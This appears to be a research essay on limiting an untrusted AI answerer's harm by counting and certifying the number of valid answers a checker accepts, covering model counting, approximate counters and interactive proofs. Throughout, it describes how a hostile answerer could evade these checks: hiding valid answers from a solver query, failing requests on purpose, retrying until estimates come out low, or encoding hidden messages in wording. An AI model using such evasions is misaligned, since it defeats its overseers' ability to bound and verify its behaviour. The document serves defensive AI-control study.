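In 2022 Wentworth defined bits of optimization as the divergence between the actual distribution and a reference distribution, which describes what would happen without the optimizer. For example, if a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots, and tilting the box makes it equally likely to end up in any of four of them, the tilt provides log2(16/4) = 2 bits of optimization. He proved that the number of bits cannot increase as the effects of the optimization spread.

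To apply the theorem to an answerer, let Y be its answer and Z some later result, such as whether the painting arrives. P describes the actual answerer and Q the reference. Assume that the answer affects the result in the same way in both cases, so that Z has the same probabilities given Y under P and Q. The divergence of the pair (Y, Z) can be split up in two ways:

D(Y, Z) = D(Y) + D(Z given Y)

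D(Y, Z) = D(Z) + D(Y given Z)

Here D(Z given Y) is the divergence between the two conditional distributions of Z, averaged over the answers that the actual answerer gives, and D(Y given Z) is the corresponding average over results. By assumption, D(Z given Y) is zero, so the first line gives D(Y, Z) = D(Y). In the second line, D(Y given Z) is at least zero. Therefore

D(Z) ≤ D(Y)

Repeating the argument for each later stage extends it to any number of stages. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality, and van Erven and Harremoës list it for every divergence in the family they study, including the worst-case divergence.

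Suppose the thieves on route D succeed half the time and no other route carries any risk. An honest answerer then leads to theft with probability 1/16, and one that always proposes D leads to theft with probability 1/2. The divergence falls from three bits for the route to about 1.05 bits for the theft, even though theft is eight times as likely. The worst-case version of the divergence stays at three bits.

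The assumption about Y and Z can easily fail if the answerer knows more than its users. Suppose the thieves pick one of the four routes at random each day, and the answerer finds out which and proposes it. Over many days it proposes each route equally often, as a random choice would, so the divergence for the route is zero. But whichever route it proposes, the chance of an ambush there is now 1 instead of 1/4, so the theorem doesn't apply.

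Including the thieves' position in Y fixes this. With random routes, there are 16 equally likely pairs of route and position. The hostile answerer leaves only the four pairs in which route and position match, a difference of two bits, which equals log2 N.

The theorem also doesn't measure how large an effect is. One commenter imagined sending a remote server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then reshapes the world. The code is short, so it represents few bits. Another commenter replied that the sender would still need to supply more bits to choose the superintelligence's aim. This is true, but the outcome could still be bad if most of the possible aims are bad.

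### What to compare with

Commenters' main objection to Wentworth's result was about the reference distribution. One commenter had illustrated the theorem with a video game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs a second. A player supplies 36 million bits in an hour, so any outcome the player brings about in that time must already have had a probability of at least 1 in 2^36,000,000.

This holds only if the reference is a player who presses buttons at random. In a real game, if the player walks away, nobody presses anything. Relative to that reference, a single press has infinite divergence, and the theorem sets no limit. With random presses there is a limit, but the objector thought it trivial, because if every sequence of presses has at least probability p, so does any result the player can bring about. Someone replying suggested using a player acting on instinct as the reference, but didn't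 know how to construct one.

A trivial limit is still useful for an untrusted answerer. The N-fold bound on harm from the worst valid answer rests on the same observation, and it needs no model of what a normal answerer would do. The bound's weakness is that users may not care about random valid answers. A random proof that passes a checker might be full of pointless detours, and no one would have read it.

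The comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* contain a similar dispute about a robot that tidies a room. Its owner believes the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so the owner credits the robot with 11 bits. An owner who put the chance at 1 in a million would credit the same robot with about 20 bits. One commenter found it strange that a measure of what the robot does should depend on somebody's beliefs. The reply was that the owner could run an experiment, setting up the same messy room with and without the robot. This is possible with a room, but a museum that wants to compare its answerer with an honest one would first need an honest answerer that can solve the same problem.

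### Variety in a language model's answers

One substitute for counting valid answers is to measure how much a system's answers vary. Users can ask a language model the same question many times and estimate the entropy from how often each answer appears. Suppose they ask for a route 80 times and every reply is worded differently. The entropy by wording is log2 80, or about 6.3 bits, the maximum for 80 replies. But if 40 replies propose route A, 20 propose B, and ten each propose C and D, the entropy by meaning is 1.75 bits. For most harms the meaning matters more, although a system could use the wording to pass a hidden message.

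Neither number limits what the model could choose. If all 80 replies had proposed A, the estimated entropy by meaning would have been zero, but the checker would still accept D. Even if the model picks at random with fixed probabilities, 80 replies without D can't rule out, at the 95% confidence level, that it chooses D up to about 3.7% of the time. A hostile model could also change its choice with the painting, proposing A for every cheap one and D for the first valuable one. Tests that used only cheap paintings would never reveal this.

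Variety among the replies gives only a lower bound on the discretion. If the replies include four different valid routes, then N is at least four.

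## Counting valid answers exactly, and why it is hard

The N-fold limit on harm is useful only if we know N or an upper bound on it. For the row of four coloured points, three multiplications gave N exactly. For most checkers, nobody knows such a shortcut, and a computer that can check an answer in a millisecond may have no practical way to count the answers that would pass.

### From a checker to a formula

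Programs that count valid answers usually work on logical formulas. Each variable in a formula is either true or false, and each clause lists some variables or negated variables, at least one of which must hold. For example,

(x1 or x2) and (not x2 or x3)

has three variables and two clauses. Computer scientists call an assignment that satisfies every clause a model. Finding the number of models is model counting, also written #SAT, where SAT stands for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula has any model at all.

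Three variables have 2^3 = 8 assignments, few enough to try them all, but splitting on x2, which appears in both clauses, is quicker. If x2 is true, the first clause holds, the second requires x3 to be true, and x1 can be either, which gives two models. If x2 is false, the second clause holds, the first requires x1 to be true, and x3 can be either, which gives two more. So N = 4, and an answerer that could give any of these models would have two bits of discretion.

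A standard construction turns any fast checker into a formula of moderate size with exactly one satisfying assignment for each answer the checker accepts. For example, the Dean's dormitory rule becomes a clause "not A or not B" for each incompatible pair A and B, plus clauses that fix the number of places at one hundred.

The formula has to include the right variables. Fichte and Szeider (2026) point out in *count-catcher* that a variable occurring in no clause doubles the count. If an answer has a field of 20 binary digits that the checker ignores, N is about a million times larger and the discretion is 20 bits higher. The higher figure is correct if the users will read the field, but misleading if a program deletes the field before they see it.

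Projected model counting deals with this by counting two models as one if they differ only in variables that don't matter. Fichte and Hecher (2025), in *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023*, use the formula (a or b) and (c or d) as an example. It has nine models, but if only a and d matter, the count is four, because every combination of a and d satisfies the formula when b and c are true. The same method can count outcome classes (groups of valid answers that would have the same effect when used) if a formula can describe the effect. Projected counting is probably harder than ordinary counting, because recognising even one solution can require a search for values of the ignored variables.

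### Easy to find, hard to count

*The Complexity of Computing the Permanent* (Valiant, 1979) defined #P, which is roughly the class of problems that involve counting solutions when each solution is easy to check. A problem in this class is #P-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. "Fast" here means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. #SAT is #P-complete.

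When finding a single solution is hard, counting is hard too, because anyone who knows N also knows whether it is zero. But Valiant showed that counting can be just as hard when finding a solution is easy. His simplest example asks for assignments that make a formula false. Finding one is easy because it only has to violate a single clause. A formula with n variables has 2^n assignments, so anyone who could count the ones that make it false could subtract to get the number that make it true.

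His main example is equivalent to assigning people to jobs. Suppose three nurses must cover three shifts, one each. Ann can work the first or second shift, Ben can work any, and Carla can work the second or third. A table with a row for each nurse, a column for each shift and a 1 wherever the nurse is available looks like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 |
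| Carla | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A valid rota, which mathematicians call a perfect matching, uses one 1 from each row and column. If Ann takes the first shift, Ben and Carla can divide the other two either way. If she takes the second, Carla must take the third and Ben the first. That makes three valid rotas in total. Fast methods can find a valid rota even for thousands of nurses.

The number of valid rotas is the permanent of the table. To compute it from the definition, one goes through every way of pairing rows with columns, multiplies the entries at the chosen positions, and adds up the products. Each valid rota adds 1 to the sum, and any pairing that uses a 0 adds nothing. Valiant proved that computing the permanent is #P-complete. The best method he knew took roughly 2^n steps for n nurses, or about 10^30 steps for a hundred nurses.

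His proof turns any formula into a table of numbers whose permanent is 4^t times the number of models, where t is twice the total number of entries in the clauses, minus the number of clauses. The three-variable formula has four entries in two clauses, so t = 6 and the permanent is 4^6 × 4 = 16,384. Dividing by 4^6 gives the number of models, 4. Further steps reduce the problem to tables of 0s and 1s, so a fast way to count rotas would also give a fast way to count the models of any formula.

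The permanent closely resembles the determinant, which adds the same products but with a minus sign on half of them. Changing signs doesn't affect whether the sum is odd or even, so a computer can quickly tell whether the number of rotas is odd by calculating the determinant. Valiant extended this to the last few binary digits of the count, but log2 N depends almost entirely on the first few digits and on how many digits there are.

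Counting can be just as hard when each clause has only two entries. Suppose the Dean no longer requires exactly one hundred students and accepts a list of any length, as long as it contains no incompatible pair. Finding a valid list is now trivial, because an empty one passes. To write the rule as a formula, let each variable mean that a particular student is left out. Each incompatible pair then gives a clause "A is out or B is out", which has two variables and no negation.

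Counting the models of such formulas is also #P-complete. Valiant (1979), in *The Complexity of Enumeration and Reliability Problems*, proved the same for many natural counting problems that had not previously seemed hard. These results allow one problem to be solved by calling a counter for another several times and doing arithmetic on the counts. Fichte and Hecher expect two-entry formulas to be slightly easier under stricter rules about how the counter may be used.

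Some counts are easy to compute, however. Valiant mentions spanning trees, the ways of linking a set of towns by road so that every town is connected and there are no loops. Their number equals a determinant, so a computer can find it quickly even when the number is enormous.

### What an exact count would make possible

Toda's theorem, from 1991, shows how powerful a fast exact counter would be. A question in NP is whether some answer passes a check. Harder questions alternate between "some" and "every", such as whether a company has some plan that works for every response by a competitor. The questions with any fixed number of alternations make up the polynomial hierarchy. Toda proved that a computer could quickly settle every question in the hierarchy if it could get each exact count in a single step. *Model Counting*, a research meeting report (Marquis, Hashimoto and Fichte, 2026), describes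 this as a reason to regard #SAT as much harder than SAT.

Toda's theorem also suggests that an answerer could be extremely good at finding answers and still be unable to count them. Suppose a solver could instantly find a model of any formula that has one. If the solver could then use this ability to count models exactly and quickly, the theorem would reduce every question in the hierarchy to a series of questions about whether some model exists. Most complexity theorists doubt that such a reduction is possible, but nobody has ruled it out.

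These results concern the hardest cases and don't show that N is hard to compute for any particular checker. But they explain why being able to check an answer helps so little with counting. Each run of a checker determines whether one answer is valid. If answers are 100 binary digits long and the checker tests a billion per second, testing them all takes about 40 trillion years.

Finding the valid answers one by one is faster when there are few of them. At a billion per second, a computer could list 2^40 valid answers in 18 minutes, but 2^72 would take about 150,000 years. If the answerer supplied valid answers, they would again give only a lower bound on N. Nobody knows of short, easily checked evidence that would establish an upper bound for every checker.

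### How exact counters avoid listing the answers

Exact counters start by splitting the formula into cases, as in the three-variable example, and adding the counts. When parts of the formula share no variables, counters can often save a great deal of work by counting each part separately and multiplying the results. In (a or b) and (c or d), each clause has three models, and any model of one can go with any model of the other, so the total is 3 × 3 = 9. With fifty such clauses on a hundred variables, the total is 3^50, or about 7.2 × 10^23. That is 79.2 bits of discretion, and calculating it takes only fifty small counts and their product.

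Counters also store the results for parts they have already counted, which is called caching. Consider a chain of 100 variables with the clauses (x1 or x2), (x2 or x3) and so on up to (x99 or x100). If x1 is true, the first clause holds and a chain of 99 variables remains. If x1 is false, x2 must be true, which satisfies the first two clauses and leaves a chain of 98. So, writing c(n) for the number of models of a chain of n variables,

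c(n) = c(n − 1) + c(n − 2)

A chain of one variable has two models and a chain of two has three, so the next counts are 5, 8 and 13. A program without a cache would count the chain of 98 variables twice, the chain of 97 three times, and so on, and would need over 10^20 steps. With a cache, it counts each chain once and needs about a hundred steps. The full chain of 100 variables has 9.3 × 10^20 models, or 69.7 bits. Every clause in this formula has two variables and no negation. Counting is #P-complete for such formulas in general, but the chain structure makes this one easy.

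*On Top-Down Pseudo-Boolean Model Counting* (2025) lists D4, GPMC, Ganak and SharpSAT-TD as recent competition winners that work this way. In *gDMC*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) give a seven-variable example that combines several of the steps. When x7 is false, the formula has 12 models. When x7 is true and x1 is false, x3 must be true and the only remaining clause is (x4 or x5), which has three models. x2 and x6 can each be true or false, so this case adds 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 models. When x7 and x1 are both true, the formula separates into (x4 or x5), which has three models, and a group of five clauses, which has none. This case adds 3 × 0 = 0 models, so the total is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24.

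The same example shows how a counter can go wrong. When a combination of values leads to a contradiction, the program adds a clause that rules it out, so it doesn't explore that combination again. Suppose it has added (not x1 or x4). This clause follows from the whole formula, but not from the part (x4 or x5) alone. When x1 is true, the clause forces x4 to be true, so the program finds two models for that part instead of three. The error doesn't affect the total at first, because the program multiplies the result by zero. But if the program stores the 2 in its cache, it may reuse that wrong count elsewhere.

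Such an error could seriously understate an answerer's discretion. If a program counted two models instead of three in each of fifty identical parts, it would report 2^50 models instead of 3^50, which is 29 bits too few. Xu and colleagues prove that this kind of error can occur only when one of the neighbouring parts has no models, so a program can prevent it by first checking that every part has at least one. Marquis and colleagues report that bugs are still common in model counters. Most counters output only a number, so a user can't see when it is wrong. This is one reason researchers have developed proofs that a count is correct.

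Some counters also produce a compiled version of the formula. The three-variable formula becomes

(x2 and x3) or (not x2 and x1)

Here each "and" joins parts with no variables in common, so their counts multiply. The "or" joins two alternatives that can't both hold, so their counts add. The first alternative leaves out x1, which can be true or false, so it has two models. The second leaves out x3 and also has two, so the formula has four models in total.

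Once a program has compiled a formula, it can quickly answer other questions about the formula. To count the models in which x1 is true, it recalculates the two alternatives and gets 1 + 2 = 3. Users could find out in this way what share of the valid answers has a feature they are worried about, provided they can express the feature in terms of the variables. But the compiled version can be vastly larger than the original.

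### Which formulas defeat the counters

The best counters still fail on many of the formulas used to test them. *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter* (Soos and Meel, 2025) tested a new version of the counter Ganak on 1,600 formulas from past Model Counting Competitions, an annual contest between such programs. With a limit of one hour per formula, Ganak finished 1,121 and left 479, or 30%, without a count. The best earlier program finished 1,032.

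More computers help, but less than they do in a search for a single solution. A search can stop as soon as one machine finds a solution, while a count isn't complete until every machine has finished. In 2026, Xu and colleagues ran several distributed counting programs on formulas from the most recent competition, using 128 processor cores and a limit of 15 minutes per formula. Three earlier programs solved 35, 104 and 108 formulas. Xu and colleagues' program solved more, mainly by letting idle machines take over work from busy ones.

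The difficulty of exact counting depends more on how the variables are connected than on how many there are. A chain of a million variables is easy, because fixing any variable in the middle separates the left side from the right. An n × n grid is much harder, because a counter has to fix a whole row of variables to cut it in half, and that row can have up to 2^n combinations of values. Treewidth, which measures this kind of difficulty, is 1 for a chain and n for an n × n grid. Formulas from real applications often have a high treewidth.

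Colouring problems on grids quickly run into this limitation. At the meeting described by Marquis and colleagues, Stefan Szeider presented a compilation method that arranges the variables by their positions in the grid. It could handle 12 × 12 grids, while another program's search ran out of time at 9 × 9. His method works best when each constraint involves only nearby points, and a different approach does better when constraints extend across a whole row or column. If a checker mixes every digit of an answer with every other, as a cryptographic hash function does, a counter could probably separate or reuse very little.

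### Counting the completed Sudoku grids

People can sometimes exploit a problem's symmetry to count far more answers than a general-purpose program could. Sudoku is an example. A completed grid has 81 cells, and each row, column and 3 × 3 block contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A program can check a grid almost instantly. There are 6,670,903,752,021,072,936,960 valid grids, or about 6.67 × 10^21, so an answerer asked for any completed grid has 72.5 bits of discretion.

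Bertram Felgenhauer and Frazer Jarvis published this count in 2005. They first assumed that the top-left block reads 123, 456, 789 from top to bottom. Renaming the digits turns any other arrangement of that block into this one, so they could multiply the count for this arrangement by the number of arrangements, 9! = 362,880, to get the total.

They then counted the ways to fill the other two blocks in the top three rows. In the top row, the middle block needs three of the digits 4 to 9, and the right-hand block gets the other three. If the middle block gets 456 or 789, the rules determine which digits go in each of the remaining rows of both blocks. Each of the 18 other choices leaves three possibilities, for a total of 2 + 18 × 3 = 56. Each of the six groups of three digits can appear in any of six orders, so there are

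56 × 6^6 = 2,612,736

ways to fill the two blocks.

The remaining step was to count the ways to complete the other six rows, about seven billion on average for each of these 2,612,736 starts. Many starts must have the same number of completions because, for example, swapping two columns within a block turns every completion of one start into a completion of another. Using such symmetries, Felgenhauer and Jarvis sorted the starts into 44 groups. They used a computer to count the completions for one start in each group, multiplied each count by the size of its group, added the products and multiplied the sum by 9!.

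Fichte and Szeider used symmetry in a similar way to count Latin squares of order 8, which are 8 × 8 grids where each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. Their formula has 512 variables, one for each combination of cell and symbol. They sorted the squares into seven types by their second row and divided these further, which left 737 separate counts. The total is about 1.09 × 10^20, or 66.6 bits. At the latest competition, some counters also detected when one part of a formula was a relabelled copy of another, so they could reuse its count.

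The number of completed Sudoku grids doesn't determine how many solutions a particular puzzle has. A puzzle needs at least 17 given digits to have a unique solution, and some puzzles with 17 do have one. But any 17 cells can hold at most 9^17, or about 1.7 × 10^16, combinations of digits, so each combination leaves an average of at least 400,000 valid grids. Two puzzles with digits in the same 17 cells can therefore differ by more than 18 bits in the discretion they leave. Finding out how much a particular puzzle leaves requires counting its solutions.

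## Estimating the count when the only strong solver is untrusted

An estimate of the number of valid answers, N, is enough for users who want to limit an answerer's discretion, because being off by a factor of two changes log2 N by only one bit. An estimate is also far easier to get than an exact count if a reliable solver can tell whether a formula has a solution. But the only solver strong enough may be the answerer itself, which gains if users think it has less choice than it does.

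### Counting one random cell

In 1983, the computer scientist Larry Stockmeyer found a way to estimate the number of solutions to a problem with a few queries to a solver. His method divides the solutions at random into cells of roughly equal size, counts the solutions in one cell and multiplies by the number of cells.

Programs usually create the cells with random parity constraints. To make one, the program tosses a coin for each variable to decide whether to include it, then tosses once more to decide whether the number of included variables that are true must be odd or even. Each solution has a 1/2 chance of satisfying the constraint, and knowing whether one solution satisfies it gives no information about any other. Adding m constraints is therefore like picking one of 2^m cells at random.

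The formula (x1 or x2) and (not x2 or x3) has four models: 011, 100, 101 and 111, where the digits are the values of x1, x2 and x3. Suppose the random constraint requires exactly one of x1 and x3 to be true. Two models satisfy it, 011 and 100, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. Other constraints can give worse estimates. If x1 must be true, three models remain and the estimate is 6, and if x1 must be false, one remains and the estimate is 2.

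Larger cells and repetition make the estimate more reliable. *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013) introduced ApproxMC, a program that keeps doubling the number of cells until the chosen cell is small enough to count. It repeats this many times and returns the median estimate. Users choose a tolerance ε and an error probability δ, and the estimate lies between N/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)N with probability at least 1 − δ.

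*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a recent version of the program with the usual settings, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. The program adds constraints until fewer than 73 solutions remain in the cell. It counts them by requesting one solution at a time from the solver, ruling out each before requesting the next, until the solver reports that none remain. A single round gives an estimate outside the permitted range with probability at most 36%. The program runs nine rounds and takes the median, which can be outside the range only if at least five of the nine estimates are, and the probability of that is at most 19%. Seven rounds would not be enough, because the limit would be 22%, which is above δ. About 280 rounds would reduce it to one in a million.

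Their worked example has two pigeons and five holes. Each pigeon must occupy at least one hole and may occupy several, but no hole may contain both pigeons, which gives 180 solutions. Adding two constraints leaves a quarter of them, or 45, on average. In the first round, 51 remained, so the estimate was 4 × 51 = 204. The median estimate over the nine rounds was 184.

With a tolerance of 0.8, the estimate of log2 N is off by at most log2 1.8, or 0.85 bits. Users who need an upper limit can add 0.85 bits to the estimate. *Scalable Approximation of Quantitative Information Flow in Programs*, by Biondi, Enescu and colleagues, tested how much time a loose tolerance saves. On one formula, raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 1 made ApproxMC between 100 and 1,000 times faster. The largest possible error rose from 0.07 bits to one bit, but the estimate was 128 bits every time. On another formula, with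 2^32 solutions to count, an exact counter stopped after two hours with only a lower bound of 22 bits. ApproxMC returned an estimate of 32 bits in less than a second.

The method also needs few questions. According to *Approximate Model Counting* (2023), Stockmeyer showed that the number of questions needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of variables, if each question is whether a chosen set contains a solution. But Traxler (2012) notes in *The Relative Exponential Time Complexity of Approximate Counting Satisfying Assignments* that a solver for such questions is indispensable unless P = NP, which would mean that finding solutions is never much harder than checking them.

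### What a dishonest solver can hide

Users can run the checker on any solution the solver produces, but they have to trust the solver when it reports that a cell holds no more solutions.

Suppose a question has 2^60 valid answers, each with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of doing harm. The answerer picks 1,024 of them and behaves as if the others didn't exist. Whatever constraints the users add, it reveals only those of the 1,024 that satisfy them. The users estimate about ten bits of discretion and multiply 1,024 by 10^-9, which gives a risk of about one in a million. With the true count, the product is over a billion, so it sets no limit on the risk. More rounds don't help, because an honest solver would give the same replies to a question that had only those 1,024 valid answers.

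The answerer cannot exaggerate in the same way, since it would have to produce valid answers that don't exist. The answers it reveals therefore give a lower bound on N, but safety requires an upper bound.

Users can get a weak upper bound by guessing. Suppose answers are 100 binary digits long, and none of a million random strings passes the checker. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about three strings in a million are valid, so the discretion is at most 81.7 bits. A trillion guesses without a success would lower the bound to 61.7 bits. Tighter bounds require evidence that the users could not have produced themselves.

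### Proving that a cell holds nothing more

One kind of evidence is a written proof that no further solution exists. Suppose the solver has listed 011 and 100 for the cell in which exactly one of x1 and x3 is true. If x1 is true, then x3 is false, and the clause (not x2 or x3) makes x2 false, which gives 100. If x1 is false, then x3 is true, and the clause (x1 or x2) makes x2 true, which gives 011. Both solutions are already on the list, so the list is complete.

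Modern solvers can write such arguments in a form that a much simpler program can check. Tan and colleagues use this to certify estimates from ApproxMC. In each round, the solver lists at least 73 solutions that satisfy all but the last constraint, which shows that the cell was still too large without it. The solver then lists the solutions that satisfy every constraint and proves that there are no others. Nine rounds need at most nine such proofs, however many times the program called the solver while searching for the right number of constraints. The constraints determine what a correct list contains, so a dishonest solver can't change the estimate without failing the check.

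The solver must not choose the constraints, or it could choose some that leave the cell nearly empty. Tan and colleagues therefore assume a trusted source of random bits. Under that assumption, they proved by computer that the checker accepts an estimate outside the permitted range with probability at most δ.

This guarantee covers only one attempt. The solver sees the constraints before it finishes its proofs, so it can pretend to fail whenever the estimate would be accurate. If users respond to each failure by trying new constraints, the solver can wait for an estimate that is too low. With δ = 0.2, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would produce a wrong estimate could be as high as 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Users can limit this risk by fixing the number of attempts in advance and choosing δ small enough to keep the total chance of a wrong estimate acceptably low.

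The proofs also take time and memory. With the same limits for checking as for counting, Tan and colleagues could certify 1,018 of 1,202 estimates, or 84.7%, while the best earlier method could certify only 623. Checking took 4.6 times as long as counting on average. Part of the problem is parity constraints, which *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (2015) describes as fundamentally difficult for resolution, a standard proof method that derives new clauses from pairs of old ones. Tan and colleagues allowed a proof to combine parity constraints directly, which made proofs 30 times smaller on average. While building the system, they also found three previously unreported problems: a bug in the solver, a slight bias in how ApproxMC drew its random bits, and a missing condition in the published proof of its accuracy.

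*Auditable Algorithms for Approximate Model Counting* (Meel, Chakraborty and Akshay, 2023) studies a version of Stockmeyer's method that needs no random bits. The answerer supplies m hash functions that each sort all possible answers into 2^m boxes. It then proves that, for every valid answer, at least one function puts that answer in a box with no other valid answer. Each valid answer therefore has its own pair of function and box, so there are at most m × 2^m valid answers.

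Suitable functions exist whenever N is at most 2^(m − 2). With 2^18 valid answers, m = 20 is enough, but the proven limit is then 24.3 bits, while the actual value is 18. The answerer can narrow this gap by treating ten copies of the question as one. The combined question has N^10 valid answers, or 180 bits, and with m = 182 the proven limit is 189.5 bits, or 18.95 bits per copy.

Meel and colleagues' audit of Stockmeyer's method, which also confirms a lower bound, requires reasoning about a much larger formula. For a question with n variables, the audit involves about n² log² n variables, or roughly 100 million when n = 1,000. Meel and colleagues found another algorithm that reduces this to about n log n, or 10,000, but it requires a more powerful solver to do the counting.

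### Proofs of exact counts

An exact counter can prove its result too. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2025) works with the compiled versions of formulas that some counters produce. For the three-variable formula, that version is (x2 and x3) or (not x2 and x1). Counting the models of the compiled version is easy, so users only need to know that it has the same models as the original formula.

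Checking that the compiled version has no extra models is simple. If x2 and x3 are true, x2 satisfies the clause (x1 or x2) and x3 satisfies (not x2 or x3). If x2 is false and x1 is true, x1 satisfies the first clause and the false x2 satisfies the second. Checking that no models are missing is harder, because it means ruling out a model of the original formula anywhere outside these two cases. Fichte and Szeider's checker confirms by direct calculation that there are no extra models, but it needs a proof from the counter to confirm that none are missing. A missing model would make an answerer's discretion look smaller than it is.

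An earlier system for certifying counts had a flaw that would have let a dishonest counter hide solutions. It checked only that each clause the counter added did not remove every solution. For example, (x1 or x3) has six solutions over three variables. Adding (x2 or not x3) leaves four, so the clause would pass and the counter could certify 4 instead of 6. Bryant and colleagues confirmed that the system would accept such a false result. They fixed the flaw with a stricter test, which allows only clauses that every solution already satisfies.

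Bryant and colleagues wrote two checkers, a fast one and a slower one that they verified by computer. Fichte and Szeider found that the fast checker reported wrong counts for 7 of 91 certificates because of an error that they could fix in one line. The verified checker's correctness proof relied on two unproved statements in a software library until Fichte and Szeider rewrote the two steps that used them. Users still have to trust the software that runs the checker.

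These proofs can be very large. Fichte and Szeider certified counts for 96 of 180 competition formulas, with proof files of up to 33.9 gigabytes. Their proof of the number of Latin squares of order 8 took up 7.9 terabytes and took 90 hours to check. On all but one of the remaining competition formulas, the programs failed to count the models or write the proof, so there was nothing to check. A very capable answerer might do that work where today's programs fail, and users would not need to trust it more than they trust today's counters. If it refused, they would at least know that they had no upper bound.

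Only the checker should read the proof, and it should report only whether the proof is valid, as in Christiano's second filter. This restriction matters because an answerer may have far more choice about a proof of several gigabytes than about the answer itself.

### Checking a count by sum-check

An answerer that can count exactly can also convince its users of the count without writing a long proof. In the sum-check protocol, which *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) attributes to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, users instead ask the answerer a series of random questions. According to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025), this lets users check a claimed number of models in time polynomial in the formula's length.

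The protocol starts by turning the formula into a polynomial. With 1 for true and 0 for false, (x1 or x2) becomes x1 + x2 − x1x2, and (not x2 or x3) becomes 1 − x2 + x2x3. The product

g(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 + x2 − x1x2)(1 − x2 + x2x3)

equals 1 for every model and 0 for every other assignment. Adding up g over all eight assignments therefore gives the number of models.

The users' program does all its arithmetic modulo a prime number, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Take 101 as the prime, and suppose the answerer claims that the sum is 4. In the first round, it leaves x1 open, adds up g over all values of x2 and x3, and sends the result, 2x1 + 1. The program checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. It then picks a random number for x1, say 5. The polynomial equals 11 there, so the answerer now has to show that g(5, x2, x3) adds up to 11 over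 the remaining variables. The next two rounds work in the same way:

| Round | Polynomial from the answerer | Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | Random choice | Value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x1 + 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | x1 = 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 4x2² − 13x2 + 10 | 10 + 1 = 11 | x2 = 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 14 − 21x3 | 14 − 7 = 7 | x3 = 10 | −196 |

Finally, the program calculates g(5, 3, 10) for itself:

(5 + 3 − 15)(1 − 3 + 30) = −7 × 28 = −196

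This and the last value in the table are both 6 modulo 101, so the program accepts the count of 4. It checked three short polynomials and evaluated g once, without going through the eight assignments.

Now suppose the answerer claims that there are only two models. It can't send 2x1 + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 4. It might instead send 4x1 − 1, whose values are −1 and 3. This polynomial agrees with the true one only at x1 = 1. If the program picks 5, the answerer has to claim in the second round that g(5, x2, x3) adds up to 19, when the true sum is 11. It must keep giving false polynomials until the program picks a point where the false polynomial and the true one agree. If that never happens, the final calculation shows that the answerer's claim is false.

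A false polynomial can agree with the true one at most at one point in the first and third rounds, and at two points in the second, where the polynomial has an x² term. The program therefore accepts a false count with probability at most 4/101, or about 4%. The program must reject any polynomial with higher powers than the true one could have, because such a polynomial could agree with the true one at more points. It must also keep each random number secret until it has received the polynomial for that round.

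A larger prime makes the chance of deception negligible. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) describes a computer-checked proof that this chance is at most the number of variables times the degree of the polynomial, divided by the size of the number system. For 100 variables, a degree of 1,000 and a prime just above 2^100, this is less than 10^-25. The prime has to be larger than the number of possible assignments anyway, because otherwise an answerer could understate the count by a multiple of the prime and still be correct modulo that prime. The conversation would involve 100 rounds and less than two megabytes of data.

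The answerer does almost all the work. In each round, it must sum g over every assignment of the remaining variables, which in general is as hard as counting exactly. Toda's theorem gives reason to doubt that being good at finding solutions is enough for this. However, *Making IP=PSPACE Practical* (2023) presents a solver that certifies its results through a related protocol, using formulas compiled into binary decision diagrams. The solver is competitive with others, and checking its results takes negligible time. It is an open question whether modern solvers that don't use such diagrams can efficiently certify their results this way.

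Sum-check can also show that a formula has no models, so in principle it could replace the written proofs in ApproxMC that a cell holds no further solutions. This would avoid the long proofs, but the answerer would still have to calculate the sums for each cell.

### Proving that a set is large or small

If nobody can produce a written proof or an exact count, a short exchange with the solver can give a rough estimate of the number of valid answers. It is easier to prove that there are many than that there are few.

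Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser devised a protocol for the easier case. As *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) describes it, the users send a random string, the answerer replies, and the users decide whether to accept the answerer's claim about the count. Suppose the answerer claims that there are at least 2^20 valid answers. The users pick a random hash function that sorts answers into 2^21 boxes, choose one box and ask for a valid answer in it. If the claim is true, the box contains one with probability at least 3/8. If there are 2^19 valid answers or fewer, the probability is at most 1/4. The users repeat this a thousand times and accept the claim if the answerer succeeds more than 5/16 of the time. The probability that an honest answerer fails this test is less than one in 2,000, and so is the probability that an answerer passes when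 there are 2^19 valid answers or fewer.

But an answerer can hide its discretion by deliberately failing the requests. To catch this, the users need to have a valid answer without the answerer's knowledge. *A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities* (Holenstein and Künzler, 2013) credits Lance Fortnow with a protocol that uses such an answer to prove that a set is small. The answer must be a uniformly random member of the set.

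For example, suppose the answerer claims there are at most 1,024 valid answers. The users pick a random hash function with 1,024 boxes and reveal which box contains their secret answer. The answerer may then name up to ten valid answers from that box, and it passes if the secret one is among them. If the claim is true, the box contains less than one other valid answer on average, so an honest answerer can name every valid answer in it at least 90% of the time. If there are instead 2^20 valid answers, naming ten from each of the 1,024 boxes would cover only 10,240 of them, so the answerer would pass less than 1% of the time.

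The users can't get their secret answer from the answerer, even by asking it to list a random cell and secretly picking one entry, because they could never pick an answer it left off the list. If it revealed only 1,024 of 2^60 valid answers, the secret answer would always be one of those 1,024, and the answerer would pass the test as if it were honest.

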